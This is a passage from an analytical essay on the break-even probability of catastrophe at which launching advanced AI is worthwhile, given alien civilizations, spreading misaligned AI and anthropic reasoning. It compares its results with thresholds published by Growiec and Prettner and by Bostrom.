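With h at one millionth, aliens make almost no difference. Even if da is 0.84, p\* falls only from 0.999999 to about 0.999994. In the earlier coin-toss example, the limit drops from nineteen heads in a row to seventeen. Aliens also make h larger, because h is measured as a fraction of Earth's share, and that share is smaller when there are aliens. But even if the share is twenty times smaller, h rises only from one millionth to twenty millionths.

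A large h changes the result. With h at 0.1, p\* is 0.9 in an empty universe, 0.72 if da is 0.64, 0.375 if da is 0.84, and 0 if da is 0.9. The break-even probability falls because aliens shrink the prize to 1 − da but don't change the value of the home that Earth puts at risk.

An h of 0.1 fits someone who counts all lives but gives a great deal of extra weight to people on Earth. For that person, a crowded universe is a strong reason for caution even if no AI would ever leave the solar system. The number fits less well with someone who thinks a flourishing solar system already contains a tenth of all the value worth having. In that case, the formula probably overstates the value of staying home, because it adds h and da. If more galaxies bring Earth's civilization less and less extra value, alien galaxies may add little too.

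### Catastrophes that spread

If every catastrophe spreads, s is 1. With h negligible, the break-even probability is

p\* = (1 − da)/(1 − m).

The table uses the two earlier estimates of d, 0.64 and 0.84, and sets h to 0. It also shows what happens if only half of all catastrophes spread, and if a misaligned AI does as much harm as a good civilization does good.

| d | a | m = 0, s = 1 | m = 0, s = 0.5 | m = −1, s = 1 |
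|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 0.64 | −1 | 1.64 | 1.24 | 0.82 |
| 0.84 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 0.84 | −1 | 1.84 | 1.30 | 0.92 |

The acceptable risk changes much more here than in the previous case. If others are as good as we would be and a misaligned AI is worthless but always spreads, the acceptable risk drops from near certainty to 36% when d is 0.64, or to 16% when d is 0.84. A civilization facing a 20% risk should therefore go ahead at the lower value of d and stay home at the higher one.

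The reason is that a civilization with good neighbors is gambling with their galaxies too.

The rows with a at −1 show the opposite effect, but the values above 1 depend on how harmful the AI is. If it is as harmful as the neighbors, p\* falls below 1, because the AI would also fill space that nobody else would have reached.

The expansion chance s matters most when it is small. With d at 0.64, a at 1 and m at 0, p\* is 0.36 if every catastrophe spreads, 0.85 if one in ten does, and 0.98 if one in a hundred does. Work that makes a misaligned AI less likely to leave Earth therefore raises the total risk worth accepting, even if it does nothing to prevent the catastrophe itself.

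Someone who estimates the two kinds of catastrophe separately can use another form of this result. If h is negligible and m is 0, the chance of a catastrophe that spreads has to stay below (1 − da) times the chance of avoiding one that stays on Earth. For example, if da is 0.64 and the chance of a catastrophe that stays on Earth is 30%, the limit for one that spreads is 0.36 × 0.7, or about 25%.

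### If others run the same risk

So far, a has stayed fixed while p varied. But some of the others may be misaligned AIs too. If those who expand are misaligned as often as we would be, and both kinds of outcome are worth the same as ours, then

a = (1 − p) + pm.

Let every catastrophe spread and set m to 0, so that a is simply 1 − p. Going ahead yields 1 − p on average, and staying home yields h + d(1 − p). Going ahead is better if (1 − p)(1 − d) is greater than h, so the break-even probability is

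p\* = 1 − h/(1 − d).

With h at one millionth and d at 0.84, p\* is back at 0.999994. The neighbors no longer matter, although they would still take 84% of the galaxies Earth left unclaimed. If Earth stayed home, those galaxies would go to civilizations with the same odds of being worthless, and the remaining 16% would stay empty.

The result holds even if only some catastrophes spread. In that case, our own failures leave more space for others, which favors going ahead. But alien failures also spread less often, so a larger share of the civilizations that expand are good, which favors staying home. When m is 0 and d stays the same, the two effects cancel exactly.

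A low p\* therefore requires others to do better than we would. Suppose every catastrophe spreads, failures are worth nothing, h is negligible, and a successful alien civilization is as good as a successful one from Earth. Earth should then go ahead if its chance of success is more than d times theirs. If aliens succeed two thirds of the time, Earth needs a chance of at least 43% when d is 0.64 and 56% when d is 0.84. A civilization that gives itself only a 10% chance should not go ahead in either case. If a successful alien civilization is only half as good as a successful one from Earth, the required chances halve.

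Evidence that AI is dangerous for every species is a much weaker reason for staying home than evidence that humanity in particular is likely to mishandle it. Suppose researchers discovered that alignment is much harder than they thought, for reasons that apply to every species. If p rose from 0.2 to 0.8 for everyone, a would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and with d at 0.64, p\* would rise from 0.49 to 0.87. The risk would still be below the break-even point. If they instead learned that humanity in particular was careless, and p rose to 0.8 while a stayed at 0.8 and p\* at 0.49, staying home would become the better choice.

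It also means that different civilizations should choose differently. Suppose half of them face a 10% risk and half a 90% risk, and they all go ahead. Then a is 0.5, and if d is 0.64, p\* is 0.68. The safer half is right to go ahead, but the other half should leave the galaxies to them. A civilization can follow this rule only if it knows how its odds compare with those of civilizations it has never seen. Humanity can study its own laboratories and governments but can only guess about everyone else's, and guessing that others are much like us leads back to the case where neighbors hardly matter.

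### If we don't know which universe we are in

Nobody knows whether the galaxies Earth didn't settle would stay empty. Averaging p\* across the possible universes gives the wrong answer, because Earth has more at stake in some universes than in others.

Suppose we are equally likely to be alone or in a crowded universe. If we are alone, Earth's share is the whole reachable universe, which counts as 1, and d is 0. In the crowded universe, Earth's share is 0.05 and d is 0.64. Assume also that others would be as good as we would be, that every catastrophe spreads, and that h and m are 0. The break-even probability is then 1 if we are alone and 0.36 in the crowded universe, and the average is 0.68.

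Now compare the expected values. Success is worth 1 if we are alone and 0.05 if we are not, for an average of 0.525. Staying home is worth nothing if we are alone and 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.032 if we are not, for an average of 0.016. So

p\* = 1 − 0.016/0.525 ≈ 0.97.

The crowded universe is just as likely, but it barely affects the decision because Earth could gain or lose so little there. Someone who reasons this way should accept almost as much risk as someone who is sure we are alone.

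Counting copies reverses this. Suppose the crowded universe contains N times as many copies of our civilization, and that each one counts, whether through the self-indication assumption or through anthropic decision theory. Then

p\* = 1 − 0.032N/(1 + 0.05N).

When N is 1,000, p\* is about 0.37, hardly above the figure for someone who is certain that the universe is crowded. When N is 100, p\* is 0.47. The simple average of 0.68 is right only when N is 20, because a factor of 20 exactly offsets Earth's share being a twentieth as large.

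The estimate of 0.64 is an average that already counts copies. The example uses it to describe a single universe, but someone who uses it as an overall estimate of d shouldn't multiply by copies again. Someone who doesn't count copies needs a different d, which might be 0.01, and p\* would then be about 0.99 even with excellent neighbors.

Using astronomy to find out which universe we are in before choosing is most valuable to someone for whom the two universes matter about equally. Suppose p is 0.6, so that Earth should go ahead if it is alone and stay home if it isn't. Without copies, the best uninformed choice is to go ahead, for an expected value of 0.4 × 0.525 = 0.21. Knowing the answer in advance raises that only to 0.216, or by 3%. With N at 1,000, the best uninformed choice is to stay home, and knowing the answer adds about 1%. With N at 20, it adds 30%. Astronomy therefore adds little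 for anyone with a firm view on counting copies, in either direction, because that view mostly settles the choice.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from a baseline of d = 0.64, a = 0.5, m = 0, s = 1 and a negligible h, which gives p\* = 0.68.

| Input changed | p\* at the lower value | p\* at the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| a: −1 or 1 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| m: −1 or 0.5 | 0.34 | 1.36 |
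| d: 0.01 or 0.84 | 0.995 | 0.58 |
| s: 0.1 or 1 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| h: 0 or 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The ranges are judgments, and a wider range would make any input look more important. Still, a and m stand out because they can move p\* from well below one half to above 1. Both describe what minds unlike ours would do with galaxies, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

The displaced fraction d has no effect on p\* when a is 0. When a is 1, raising d from 0.01 to 0.84 lowers p\* from 0.99 to 0.16. Most of that range comes from disagreement over whether to count copies. Among people who do count them, a d between 0.5 and 0.8 gives a p\* between 0.5 and 0.2, so the choice of d can still decide many cases.

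Links between civilizations' choices can undo part of the effect. If half of the civilizations that would have replaced us stay home whenever we do, the rough correction from earlier cuts d from 0.64 to 0.32. With a = 1, the break-even probability p\* rises from 0.36 to 0.68.

The analysis so far assumes a choice between now and never. Earth could also wait for better odds, but it loses more by waiting if it has neighbors, because they keep advancing. If Earth's settlers would meet others after a time T, a delay of τ lets the others take half the distance that Earth's settlers would have covered in that delay. For short delays, Earth loses a fraction of roughly 3τ/(2T) of its volume, ignoring cosmic expansion.

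Hanson and colleagues put T between about 200 million and 2 billion years. Earth would then lose 1% of its share after a delay of about 1.3 to 13 million years, compared with 50 million in an empty universe. As long as the aliens do no harm, cutting the risk of total loss by one percentage point is worth at least that long a wait. It is worth a longer wait if they use the space well, because they get whatever Earth loses by being late. Even in an unusually crowded universe, there is no reason to hurry by a few centuries.

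### Published break-even calculations

Economists and philosophers have recently calculated how much risk from advanced AI is worth accepting. The calculations compared here leave out aliens, yet their thresholds still range from 0.28% to 97%.

The low figure comes from Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, the technology either raises consumption growth from 1.75% to 30% a year or kills everyone at once. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year and has a risk aversion of 1.5, which means that utility can never rise above a fixed ceiling, however much consumption grows. This planner should develop the technology only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. With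 a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without a ceiling, and the threshold is about 45%.

Their condition has the same form as 1 − h, where h is the value of a future without the technology divided by the value of one where it succeeds. A threshold of 0.28% means that h is 0.9972. On those assumptions, ordinary growth already provides 99.72% of the value of a future where the technology succeeds, so people have very little to gain by gambling on it.

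That 0.9972 depends heavily on how far today's consumption is above the level at which life has zero value. Growiec and Prettner's results imply a ratio of about 47,000, which puts present-day humanity within half a percent of the ceiling before the planner chooses anything. If the ratio were 20, the same equations would raise the threshold from 0.28% to 14%, and the threshold with a risk aversion of 1 from 45% to about 72%. Growiec and Prettner stress that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion and should be treated with caution. The choice of this baseline is another reason for caution.

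Their planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over the main decisions. By then, discounting at 3% a year leaves only 0.28% of the value of a constant stream still to come, which is why the same number appears in both results. Galaxies play no part because, at that rate, a good life a million years from now counts for less than 1/10¹³⁰⁰⁰ as much as a good life today. For the same reason, adding any number of aliens to the model would change nothing.

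The high figure comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, who counts only the interests of people already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so the break-even risk is about 97%. More generally, the threshold is

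x < 1 − (q₀ m₁)/(q₁ m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. (This m is unrelated to the value of a misaligned AI.) The fraction again serves as h, and with equal quality of life it is 40/1400, or about 0.03. If superintelligence added only 20 years, h would be two thirds and the threshold would fall to 33%.

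In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressly leaves out aliens, anthropic reasoning and the interests of people who might never exist. He had planned to also analyze the timing for all possible future people, but the online version leaves that for later work "which might never get done." Häggström finds the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make the far future a moral concern. He also notes that even when the model allows for waiting, launching immediately is optimal under some settings with a 95% risk of doom.

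Aliens wouldn't change the 97% either, because settlers reaching distant galaxies in hundreds of millions of years add nothing to the lives of people alive now. But aliens do change the threshold for someone impartial, who counts every future life equally. In an empty universe, that person should accept slightly more risk than Bostrom's threshold if the choice is now or never. If the aliens are as good as us, d is 0.64 and a worthless AI would always spread, the impartial threshold is 36%. At risks between 36% and 97%, concern for people alive today favors launching, while concern for everyone who might ever live favors leaving the galaxies to the aliens.
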